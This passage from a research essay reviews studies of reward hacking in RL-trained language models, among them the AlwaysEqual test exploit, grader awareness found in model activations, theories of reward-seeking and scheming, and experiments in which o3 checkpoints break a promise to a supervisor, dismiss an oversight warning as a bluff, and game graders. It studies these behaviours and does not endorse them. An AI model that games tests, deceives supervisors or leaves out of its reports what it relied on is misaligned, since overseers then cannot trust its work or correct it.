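| Judging correctness | Does it solve the task? | Step 27 | Step 22 |
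| Predicting acceptance | Would a limited evaluator accept it? | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Reasoning about exploits | How could it pass and still fail the task? | Step 103 | Step 96 |

Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two consecutive evaluations, began only around step 164. On this evidence, the model learned how to fool the tests before it began doing so regularly.

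One of their examples complicates this order. At step 20, the model solved a sorting problem honestly, with Python's built-in sorting function. By step 40, it was submitting an object called AlwaysEqual, which Python treats as equal to anything, so a test that compares it with the sorted list passes even though nothing has been sorted. The model's reasoning described this as a legitimate way to make the output match the target. At step 80, its reasoning expressed doubt about whether this counted. At step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem, predicted that the tests would accept it anyway, and submitted it.

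The same trend appears across a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, the model argued that 82% were correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it called only 14% correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong.

A model can therefore stumble on a flaw and earn reward for exploiting it before recognizing it as a flaw. Training rewarded AlwaysEqual while the model still thought it was a proper answer, much as GenProg's selection process, which involved no thought, kept the empty list. So the incentive in premise 3 can exist before the recognition in premise 2.

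The marking scheme explains most of the apparent conflict between this and the early date for judging correctness. The two marking models scored how clearly the model assessed a solution and how well it supported its view, not whether the view was right, so a confident, detailed argument that AlwaysEqual sorts a list could get a high mark. Reasoning about exploits is better evidence that the model recognised the gap, because a high mark required a specific mechanism by which a failing solution could pass. Even so, the question included a hint that such mechanisms might exist, so it measured what the model could work out with that hint.

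Understanding seems to have come before *frequent* exploitation. Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known hacks on which the model did well on all three questions. They then compared checkpoints that were hacking less than 5% of the time. Twenty steps later, checkpoints with low scores had a hack rate of 5%, while those with high scores had reached 37%. The score therefore helped predict later hacking in a way that the current hack rate alone would not have.

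Someone reading the model's chain of thought would also have missed about a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked.

The researchers next copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 0.40, and changed the reward without telling it. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the remaining one, and the model got better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it used it more. When they rewarded true success instead, the hack rate fell to 0.03, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps of this training, they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

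A model can thus stop exploiting a flaw and still know about it. Habit might also partly explain the quick relapse, since the model had written AlwaysEqual many times and could resume without much thought. Random rewards, unlike honest ones, brought the combined score back towards 0.15, its level early in training.

Premise 2 also makes a claim about capability, and here the study offers a comparison of sizes. Beigi and colleagues ran the same training on four models from the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their figures for the three smaller ones are as follows:

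| Parameters | Combined score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The smallest model barely learned to recognise the gap, while the others learned to recognise it well. This fits premise 2, but it doesn't show whether poor understanding led to less hacking or the reverse. A model that rarely finds an exploit has few chances to learn from one, so the smallest model's poor understanding could be a result of its low hack rate as well as a cause.

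Among models of similar size, better understanding also did not always go with more exploitation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained to follow instructions had the highest combined score of the models compared, 0.82, but its hack rate was 0.48, about the same as that of models scoring between 0.60 and 0.65. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its earlier safety training partly limited its hacking.

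### Removing what the model knows

To test whether the three abilities contribute to hacking, Beigi and colleagues interfered with the model's activations. An activation can be treated as a vector h, a long list of numbers. For each ability, they took the average activation just before answers that got high marks and subtracted the average just before answers that got low marks:

v = mean(h before high-scoring answers) − mean(h before low-scoring answers)

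The result is a direction in the space of activations. On examples that had played no part in finding it, it could tell high-scoring answers from the rest quite well. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly between 85% and 90% of the time. To remove the ability, the researchers subtracted the part of the activation that lay along this direction:

h′ = h − α (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

Setting α = 1 removes the entire component along v. The activation dates in the table above depend on the same directions, which the researchers found from the model's own answers, so the dates don't independently confirm the order.

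Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. It hardly affected ordinary programming ability, with accuracy on problems without an evaluator falling from 0.61 to 0.59. This is the study's best evidence that representing the gap helps a model exploit it.

But the intervention also made the model fail the flawed tests more often and write fewer honest solutions of the kind that passed those tests but only some of the complete tests. The directions seem to represent something broader than cheating, such as attention to what an evaluator will accept. Beigi and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the directions play a causal role, not as a remedy.

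Checkpoints with higher combined scores also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. The combined score accounted for 77% of the variation between checkpoints and began to rise about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. But both rose during training, and an earlier rise alone doesn't show that understanding the tests made the other answers worse.

### Awareness that stays out of the text

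Anthropic has examined the activations of much more capable models using a natural language autoencoder, part of which translates an activation into a short English description. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and translated the activations at fifty random points in each. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed reasoning about a grader.

In around 5% of episodes, the model showed signs of knowing that it was being graded, even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model had written nothing about it. Anthropic judged that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. This smaller figure includes episodes in which the prompt did mention grading, and Anthropic considers many of them fairly harmless.

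Neither percentage is precise. Fifty points cover only a small part of a long episode, so the method could miss much of the awareness, but the judging model could also report awareness where there was none. Both figures are averages over training and may not describe the finished Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with different safeguards. It describes a programming task in which Mythos 5 found a finished reference solution in the project's history. Nothing in the task forbade looking at it. In its visible reasoning, the model acknowledged the reference and justified matching it partly as good style. Its activations, translated into text, described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and "not just 'matching the grader'". The model did not mention the reference in its final report to the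 user.

The company studied this awareness more systematically in a different version of the model. It divided its programming environments, the sets of tasks used in training, by how easily a model could exploit the AI graders. Awareness increased during training and was more common in environments with easier graders to exploit. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in those environments. Most awareness was passive, a background belief that the work would be graded.

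To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic used a version of the same subtraction. It compared activations on a phrase in which the assistant was writing code with activations on phrases in which the assistant was writing code and would be graded, or was exploiting a model judge. It then suppressed the difference while the model worked in the riskier environments, weakly enough that the quality of the model's output barely changed.

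The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following the user's instructions, and the part of its reward that depended on these behaviours also fell. The content of its solutions and its approach to the problems changed little. So awareness of the grader helped the model earn reward, but mostly by changing how it presented its work. This looks more like polishing a report before a performance review than deliberately passing off bad work.

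Anthropic warns that the tool for translating activations sometimes invents things, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about the idea or acting on it. Programming tasks include many tests, so some association with grading is expected. A second method, comparing activations directly with those for phrases about grading, broadly agreed with the translations. A third, which tries to break activations down into recognisable features, did not find grader awareness. Even an accurate description would not show what the model would do if it believed that the grader wanted something else, so Højmark and colleagues change models' beliefs and observe how they behave.

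Anthropic found little awareness of graders in transcripts from its own everyday use of the model. It then rewrote some training prompts to look more like ordinary use. The presentation habits became less common and the reward fell, but awareness of graders dropped only modestly, so something about the training prompts besides their effect on awareness must also have encouraged these habits.

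## From knowing the difference to caring about the reward

A model that knows what the programmer wants from her sorting function is better able to write it. It can guess that she needs her original list left unchanged, and it can warn her that her tests would pass a function that returns an empty list. Knowing about the gap between what her tests reward and what she wants is as useful to a model trying to help her as to one trying only to pass the tests, so understanding alone favours neither aim.

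In a similar case, Beigi and colleagues switched their model to honest rewards, and it almost stopped exploiting the tests, although it could still explain how to exploit them. Much bad output also comes from misunderstanding, which should become rarer as models improve. Premise 4 therefore needs its own argument.

### A genie that understands the wish

In the early 2010s, some critics of AI safety research made a bolder version of this point. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. The critics argued that an AI that misread the instruction so badly would be too confused about the world to become powerful.

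Safety researchers replied that a machine can know what we want and not care. What people mean is a fact about the world, and a system can get that fact right while pursuing something else. A superintelligent genie might predict exactly how much its makers would regret an action and take it anyway. The makers also couldn't simply tell it to adopt their true wishes once it was clever enough to work them out. They would have to put that instruction into a form that the early, less clever system could follow, without the later system's help.

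Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the problem through the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that brings about whatever future its user specifies. It has a Regret Button, and every specification heavily penalizes futures in which the user presses it. When the user tries to get his mother out of a burning building, he sees something going wrong and reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls on him before he can press it, so that future scores very well. In a later note, Yudkowsky explained that the argument had always been about what an AI values, not what it could understand. A chatbot that understands an ordinary request is therefore not a counterexample.

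Like the similar point from Ngo and colleagues, this gives no reason to expect an unhelpful AI. It also describes people writing a goal by hand before the machine understands anything. Language models learn what people mean from text long before reinforcement learning starts, so trainers can strengthen behaviour that already draws on an idea of what the user wants, without defining that idea themselves. But a model may also have an idea of what its judge rewards, and the same training can strengthen behaviour that draws on that idea.

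One reader of Cotra's essay thought a model was more likely to end up trying to help people than trying to get reward. The model could learn roughly what people want, keep getting better at it, and pick up a few tricks for cases where its raters make mistakes. Helping people would already earn it nearly all of the reward, so there would be little pressure to replace that goal with getting reward.

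Cotra answered that what a judge rewards and what the judge wants differ slightly on almost every complicated task, because a little flattery or concealment nearly always raises the reward. The reader found this convincing, but still wondered whether a model would learn such tricks one by one or derive them from a general aim of getting reward. That is a better question than whether there is pressure to use them. A helpful model with a few habits of flattery is a nuisance, and Cotra's answer does not show that training would turn it into anything else.

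### Reward as a trainer of habits

Turner has argued since 2022 that reward need not become a model's goal. In the kind of RL that Turner mainly has in mind, a reward makes the thinking that led to it more likely to recur in similar situations, and so "chisels" habits into the network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* borrows one of Turner's examples, a robot with roughly the habit of moving its arm to grab trash when there is some near the centre of the picture.

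Suppose a person presses a button to reward this robot whenever it puts trash in the can, and the robot eventually works out what the button does. Turner thinks it still won't go for the button, because its training has strengthened thoughts about trash and none about buttons. A robot that cares about clearing up trash might even avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about pressing buttons. People can likewise avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

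Turner argues that training can select for reward without producing systems that want reward. If selecting for something always produced a desire for it, evolution would have made people want to pass on their genes. Instead, it produced people who want food, company and children, and who use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets reward exactly when trash goes into the can, training can't favour wanting the reward over wanting the trash in the can.

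This argument is persuasive for robots that know nothing about reward. When people asked why an early-stage agent wouldn't start thinking about reward and have training strengthen those thoughts, Turner replied that it might as well start thinking about the colour of the walls. That reply is weaker for language models, because their training data includes text about reinforcement learning, and the o3 checkpoints wrote about scoreboards and watchers in the middle of their tasks. Turner conceded in 2025 that a language model could have thoughts about reward from the start and that training might well reinforce them, so whether this happens needs to be tested experimentally.

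Reward can also shape what a learner wants without becoming the thing it wants. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats a reward signal as evidence about what is valuable. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without having taken a bite. In the standard picture of RL, the learner both learns from the reward and aims for it. In de Font Reaulx's alternative, the learner only learns from the reward, and could conclude that a particular reward had been misleading.

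### Working hard and being judged to work hard

Turner also compares two boys whose mother wants them to do well at school. One values working hard and behaving well, while the other values doing whatever his mother would *judge* to be working hard and behaving well. While the boys are young, you can't tell them apart.

Then the second boy gets to know his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing it, favors plans that involve being near him. So the boy does a little less homework and hangs around the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgment, until he finds a meaningless scribble on a blackboard that would make her approve of anything. The first boy could find these flaws too, but he would have no use for them.

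Ability makes the second boy worse because the more plans he can think of, the more his mother tends to overrate the one she likes best. Suppose his plans are all equally good, and her opinion of each is its true worth plus a random error that follows a bell curve. If he picks her favourite of 10 plans, she overrates it by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error on average. With 1,000 plans, the average rises to about 3.2.

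The comparison favours the first child, but critics of Turner's argument pointed out that the mother could easily fail to raise him. She might instead raise a boy who values doing difficult things, and who signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Turner's answer is that imperfect values can still lead to good results, whereas a boy who searches for flaws in his mother's judgement will find them however few there are. That seems right if the search is very wide, but the difference is much smaller for a model that considers only two or three ways of writing a function.

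The mother can shape either boy only through her approval, and both hear the same praise for the same homework.

### What selection favours

The usual argument for expecting the second boy is that training selects whatever does well by its standards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes this argument about any "cognitive pattern", meaning a computation inside a model that affects its behaviour. A pattern's influence is how much the model's behaviour would change without it. Patterns gain influence when they lead to behaviour that training rewards, but how much they gain also depends on how likely they were to arise.

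A coding agent might be rewarded for the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that cares only about passing the correct ones misses some of the reward. An agent that aims at the reward itself can collect all of it. An agent with a long-term aim of its own can too, if it sees high scores as the way to be kept and used. But an agent with several smaller motives, such as passing tests of any kind and pleasing the reward model, can also collect all of it if training has balanced those motives well.

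The argument therefore counts against the motivation that the developers intended, at least where their scoring is flawed, but it doesn't show which of the other motivations is more likely. It also doesn't rule out the intended motivation, which could keep most of its influence while a few unintended habits get the reward it would miss. Present-day models don't get the maximum possible reward, and many probably finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have been rewarded.

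An honest model that loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to a faulty test might learn to believe that developers like hard-coded answers, rather than learn to want the reward. It would have the same motivation as before but a worse understanding of what developers want. This might be what METR saw on the tasks where o3 insisted that its exploits were what the user wanted. Such a model should stop once someone convinces it that users don't want the exploits.

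How much the starting point matters is the subject of Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from an AI safety research group. In the simplest of these models, a system chooses between a few patterns, and each training step changes the weight behind a pattern i in proportion to

πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the current probability of the pattern, rᵢ is the reward it earns and r̄ is the average reward. If two patterns earn the same reward and one is twice as likely at the start, it gets twice the push at the first step. Its lead then grows for as long as some worse pattern remains. Training has no preference between the two, but one of them ends up dominating.

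Geodesic then gives the patterns different rewards. Honest work earns 0.8, because the system can solve only 80% of its tasks, and a hack that always works earns 1. If the two start out equally common, the system learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare enough, the system learns honest work first and takes up the hack only after much more training. When training relies on small samples, as it does in practice, luck in the first few steps can determine which the system learns first.

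A favourable start could therefore last a long time, but not forever. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a definite starting point for language models. On this account, a model learns to play many characters while it learns to predict text, and further training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, we should predict a model's motives by asking what sort of character would behave as the training rewards. A helpful assistant with some bad habits may be a more natural answer than a character that cares only about its score.

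### Meinke's race between reward-seeking and local skill

Geodesic's models have only one task, while developers train theirs on many. In *Physics of RL* (2026), Alexander Meinke asks whether training on many tasks could make reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

Meinke sorts attempts at a task into two kinds. In some, the model reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In the rest, it relies on whatever it has learned about the task. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, a the average reward of such attempts, and b the average reward of the others. The expected reward on the task is

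R = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Meinke calls a the reward-seeking skill and b the local skill, "local" because what a model learns on one task may be of little use on the next. The difference a − b is the skill gap. Suppose the model thinks about reward in one attempt out of a hundred, and that a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. Thinking about reward helps a lot when it happens, but R is only 0.402.

Training raises p whenever the gap is positive. If it follows the slope of R, the push on the log-odds of p is

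p(1 − p)(a − b)

which is about 0.002 here. The push is tiny because the model so rarely has the thought that would earn it the extra reward. Meanwhile both skills improve with practice, and the local skill gets 99% of the practice. Meinke lets both of them reach full marks eventually. So there is a race. If the local skill catches up while reward-seeking is still rare, there is no longer any advantage to select for, and reward-seeking stays rare.

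The outcome depends partly on how fast each skill improves with a given amount of practice, which Meinke calls its learnability. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts ahead and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves faster. One commenter suggested this might happen because a model that thinks explicitly about reward could be more likely to try strategies that turn out to work. But the same commenter thought it quite possible that motives tied to a particular kind of task would make the best strategies easier to find.

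When a model trains on more than one task, what it learns on one can carry over to others. A model that has learned to consider what the grader will check on a programming task may do the same when writing a sonnet, whereas a trick for parsing dates won't help it with sonnets. In Meinke's simplest version with many tasks, all tasks start out the same and are equally closely related. Adding tasks has exactly the same effect as speeding up the learning of whatever transfers between them. If the habit of thinking about reward transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, each new task adds to the push towards reward-seeking, while local skills keep improving at their old pace.

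That is why varied training favours reward-seeking in this model. For any starting value of p, reward-seeking wins above a certain number of tasks, and that number is larger when p is smaller. The boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

A rough calculation shows how a threshold like that can arise. While p is small, the outcome depends roughly on p multiplied by the number of tasks, so a model that starts out ten times less likely to think about reward needs about ten times as many tasks to reach the threshold. Using the figures above, and assuming that everything is learned at the same speed and that only the habit of thinking about reward transfers, but transfers completely, the threshold is roughly 300 tasks if p starts at 1 in 100 and roughly 3,000 if it starts at 1 in 1,000. The calculation shows that a rare thought can become more common if enough different tasks reward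 it, but these numbers aren't estimates for a real model.

Meinke also simulated tasks that differ from one another. Each task was a point in an abstract space, and learning transferred more between nearby tasks. Starting skills and learning speeds varied at random. The same pattern appeared with up to 10,000 tasks, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The absolute numbers mean little because Meinke rescaled the distances between tasks to keep the thresholds within a manageable range.

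### The assumptions, and what thinking costs

The prediction depends heavily on what transfers. In the version that gives the clearest result, local skills hardly carry over, which looks too pessimistic. For *RLVE* (2025), researchers trained four language models on different-sized collections of automatically checkable tasks, then tested them on 50 kinds of task left out of training. Models trained on larger collections consistently did better on the new tasks. Having more problems of the same kinds was not enough, so the models must have learned something general from the variety.

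Some of the improvement may have been skill at working out what a checker accepts, but more likely the models got better at reasoning. If so, varied training also speeds up the competitor in Meinke's race. One commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a different reason to expect variety to favour general strategies. One pattern that works nearly everywhere, such as acquiring resources, may be simpler for a network to represent than many tailored ones. This too would favour any sufficiently general pattern, including trying to do what the user wants.

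Meinke acknowledges other simplifications. Real attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds, and the effects of different tasks may not add up. The model also assumes that the skill an AI gains at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when it *does* think about reward. That is plainly false of programming, where a reward-seeker still has to write the program. Meinke notes that correcting this would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since it could draw on all of that skill.

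The same commenter thought that the model should account for the effort of learning skills. If reward-seeking works everywhere and each local skill works in only one place, reward-seeking takes less effort to get the same results, so it should win out however rare it is at first. But reward-seeking might also depend on local skills rather than replace them. An AI that had to learn to program well anyway would then gain little by also learning to think about its grader, and training should mainly improve its programming.

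Reasoning about a grader also takes extra time and words, and some training penalises long reasoning. Meinke mentions this in a footnote and sets it aside. If the penalty is k, the push on p is proportional to a − b − k. The penalty matters most late in training. Both skills can reach full marks, so the gap between a and b eventually closes, and in the original model nothing then pushes p up or down. With even a small penalty, the push turns negative and reward-seeking begins to fade. It would survive only where thinking about the grader keeps earning enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty, for instance because the flaws in the scoring change so often that no fixed habit can keep up.

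Meinke's model doesn't include conflict cases. In it, a reward-seeker may earn its reward entirely by honest work, and the local skill may include habits of cheating. An AI model that writes AlwaysEqual without considering its score is using local skill. Meinke told a commenter that separating good behaviour from bad had not been the aim. Flawed scoring helps reward-seeking only if working out what the judge will accept works better than learning the exploits as habits. A single unchanging flaw doesn't give reward-seeking that advantage for long.

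It is also unclear whether greater capability favours reward-seeking overall. The model assumes that the system is intelligent enough to infer what its grader rewards. A more capable system would probably be better at this, which raises a, and better at the tasks themselves, which raises b. It may also know more about how AI training works and so start with a higher p. Two of these effects favour reward-seeking, but we can't tell from the theory whether they outweigh the third. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking rose as o3's training continued, which fits Meinke's account but doesn't show that the variety of tasks caused the rise.

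### Reward as an end and as a means

Even a model that pursues reward might not value it for its own sake, just as Carlsmith's engineer might want good reviews only to pay for a house. The model might have a longer-term aim and pursue reward to avoid being changed or discarded before it can achieve that aim. AI safety researchers call such a model a schemer. It is usually more worrying than a model that values reward for itself, because power is useful for almost any long-term aim.

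While people are supervising them, an AI model that values reward and one that is using it have the same reasons to behave well, and to cheat when they expect to get away with it. Geodesic's simple model of this problem contains an aligned pattern and a misaligned one that perform equally well on the training task but differently elsewhere, and a third that usually fails. Geodesic started training from several mixtures of the first two. The runs were indistinguishable on the training task throughout, but only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern turned out well on other tasks. The same would go for the two AI models, since their score depends on what they do and not on why.

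Redwood Research gives a reason to expect models to pursue reward as an end in itself. A schemer needs extra machinery, in effect a rule to pursue reward only while this serves its real aim. If pursuing reward is always the best policy in training, the exception never applies, and the unused machinery may disappear, leaving a model that simply pursues reward. But a great many long-term aims could make a model pursue reward in training, while there are only a few versions of wanting reward for itself. Neither consideration is quantified, so it is hard to say which should weigh more.

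One way to tell the two apart is to make reward conflict with survival. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers give a model full control of its own training in a sealed-off environment and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then not release it. A schemer should hold back, because it cares more about being released than about one high score.

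The test works only if the model believes the offer is real. A model that has met many traps in training has good reason to think this is another. If developers then train the model on the results, they may mostly teach it to distrust such offers. Some models would also pass without any grand long-term aim. Redwood describes "influence-seekers", which will give up reward to keep influencing the AI's behaviour.

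A reward-seeker's behavior also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose developers ask a model after a task to confess to any cheating, and reward it separately for an honest answer. A model that cares only about the reward for its answer will confess, but one that also cares about the rewards of later copies may keep quiet so that nobody fixes the loophole. The second model behaves more like a schemer, even though both value reward for its own sake.

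Selection in training may not be the only thing that shapes a model's motives, just as evolution explains a good deal about why people want status or children but very little about why someone becomes a monk. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up to the original essay, warns that the selection argument leaves out an AI's reflection on its own aims, which might turn out to be their main cause. It also predicts that AIs that share memories and talk to one another will pass on motives, much as people do.

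### What would have to be measured

Meinke thinks testing the theory on existing large training runs would be hopeless, because nobody could examine the assumptions one at a time. Researchers could instead build small cases in which they set the important quantities themselves. They would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps by a known amount, and first train a model on examples of such reasoning so that it starts with a known p. Then they would run RL on each task separately to see whether a bigger skill gap makes reward-seeking take over faster.

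The next step would be to test the model on tasks it had not trained on, to see whether the habit of thinking about reward or the ability to do the work carries over better. The last step would be to train on larger and larger sets of tasks. If Meinke is right, a model should need less of a head start as the number of tasks grows. The experiment could also vary the penalty for long reasoning, to test the objection about how much reasoning this takes.

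Geodesic proposes a way to measure how much the starting point matters. Researchers would teach a model a quirk that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, and see how often the quirk survives training when it starts out common or rare. If quirks mostly survive in proportion to how common they were, a model's motives before RL will be a good guide to its motives afterwards, at least among motives that earn the same reward.

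Meinke's experiments would also need a reliable way to recognise reward-seeking. Counting how often the model mentions graders in its reasoning isn't reliable enough, so researchers would have to change the model's beliefs about its judge, as Højmark and colleagues do.

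## Which side models take when the grader and the developer disagree

On the programmer's repaired tests, a helpful model and a reward-seeking one write the same function. Further training on such tests won't favor one over the other, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader also gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct.

If an agent was trained to go to red doors, a maze with blue doors would show whether it had learned to go to doors or to red things. Højmark and colleagues run a similar test on language models by changing what the models believe their graders reward. A model that seeks reward should then change its behaviour. The hard part is getting the model to hold the new belief.

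### Hints in the prompt

The easiest method is to put the information in the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post about the o3 checkpoints, describes a very small test in which the prompt asks for an even number but also contains a stray hint that odd numbers earn reward.

The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, no matter how the researchers worded the instructions. It ignored the hint when they relabelled the reward as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't simply acting on whatever looked out of place. Over training, the model also became more likely to follow hints about a "score" or a "grade". The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it in its reasoning.

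The researchers then told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It also sometimes did so after a warning that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

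A simple misunderstanding of the request can't explain all this, but a model might treat such a short, odd prompt as a puzzle in which the hint is the real instruction. The researchers found the model's reasoning hard to interpret because it repeatedly went through nearly every plausible reading. They also couldn't tell whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

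Højmark and colleagues tried a more systematic version. They added a note to short programming tasks, stating that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. Both o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader's style, but the late one did not consistently lean further. When the note was in the user's message, the early checkpoint leaned towards the grader by 56 percentage points and the late one by 69 if users preferred the opposite style, compared with 50 and 48 if the leadership did. When the note was in the parts of the prompt reserved for higher-priority instructions, the early checkpoint leaned further. In five other prompt-based tests, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

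The researchers concluded that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by it. One of their reasons was that the results contradicted their expectation that reward-seeking grows over training. This reason is weak because they were trying to find out whether it grows.

Their better reason is that small changes to the prompt could reverse the result. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 points, but adding a one-line label suggesting a hidden purpose made it lean away by 9 and 5 points, respectively. In its reasoning on one task, the model raised the possibility that the note was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". If a model rejects the grader's stated preference because it thinks the real examiners want it to, it is still seeking approval, but this test would count it as doing the opposite.

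### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. Language models can learn false facts from text as well as true ones. The researchers wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards a particular coding style. A language model split the description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. In one, a transcript of a company meeting, a speaker quotes OpenAI's chief executive calling double quotation marks a commitment. The researchers then trained the model under study on these documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning.

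The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy behavior it read about in them.

The first experiments used three choices of Python style that have no right answer. A program can build a list in one compact expression, called a list comprehension, or item by item in a loop. It can put text in double or single quotation marks. It can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first one.

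Changing only a model's belief about what graders reward is not enough to show whether it is seeking reward. If a model learns from documents that graders reward list comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to get the reward. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may have made it more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them.

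The researchers ran into the second possibility in their early experiments. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law and switched to comprehensions. Models trained to please different parties all shifted by about the same amount, whichever party the documents described, so the researchers could not use the test to tell whom a model was trying to please.

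The researchers solved this by training two copies of a model. One learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. Each copy trains on as much text about the grader as about users. The first copy should write more loops than the second if the model serves users, and more comprehensions if it serves the grader.

Let f be one of the two styles and R the share of answers that use it. The gap is

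R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other party. If the documents only make comprehensions more noticeable, both copies should write more of them, and the subtraction removes the increase.

Percentage points can mislead when a style is already very common or very rare, because its rate has little room to move. For their main comparisons, the researchers therefore used log-odds. Calling the two rates R₁ and R₂, the gap becomes

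Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 on this scale, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, though both are nine percentage points. The formula is undefined when a style appears in every answer or in none, so the researchers added two imaginary answers to every count, one with the style and one without.

### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty, using documents that described situations in which following a rule conflicts with finishing a task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

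In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to complete a programming job. It can use the tool only with administrator rights, and it can get those rights only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the tool. To finish the job, it has to break the promise. The two o3 checkpoints broke it at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
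|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint, but only by about 2 at the early one. At the late checkpoint, the odds were 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7, in the first condition and 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.1, in the second. At the early checkpoint, they were about 0.66 and 0.32. The differences in natural log odds are 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one.

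The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it had before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty, by contrast, changed its behaviour greatly. The model seems to have already been acting as though finishing was what counted.

The documents that made the model honest also taught it that the leadership wanted the job finished. It still kept its promise, so it followed the grader in both conditions. Its honesty depended on what it believed about grading, which gives us little reason to trust it when it thinks nobody is grading.

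With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. This would affect the gap between the two copies' rates less than either rate alone, because both copies read about honesty.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would decide its grade, called its plan "explicit deception", and knowingly went against the leadership by making the promise and breaking it.

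On the test in which a model is under pressure to falsify a log, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. But both tests closely resemble the situations in the documents, so they don't show how far the effect would extend to less familiar dilemmas.

### Loops and quotation marks

The style experiments used four checkpoints from the same o3 run and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. The four parties make six pairs, and each pair was tested with three styles in two directions, so the researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

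The researchers tested these copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of the sets included a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but they scored only the code's style. Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with.

The table gives the probability, based on the answers sampled, that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one:

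| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
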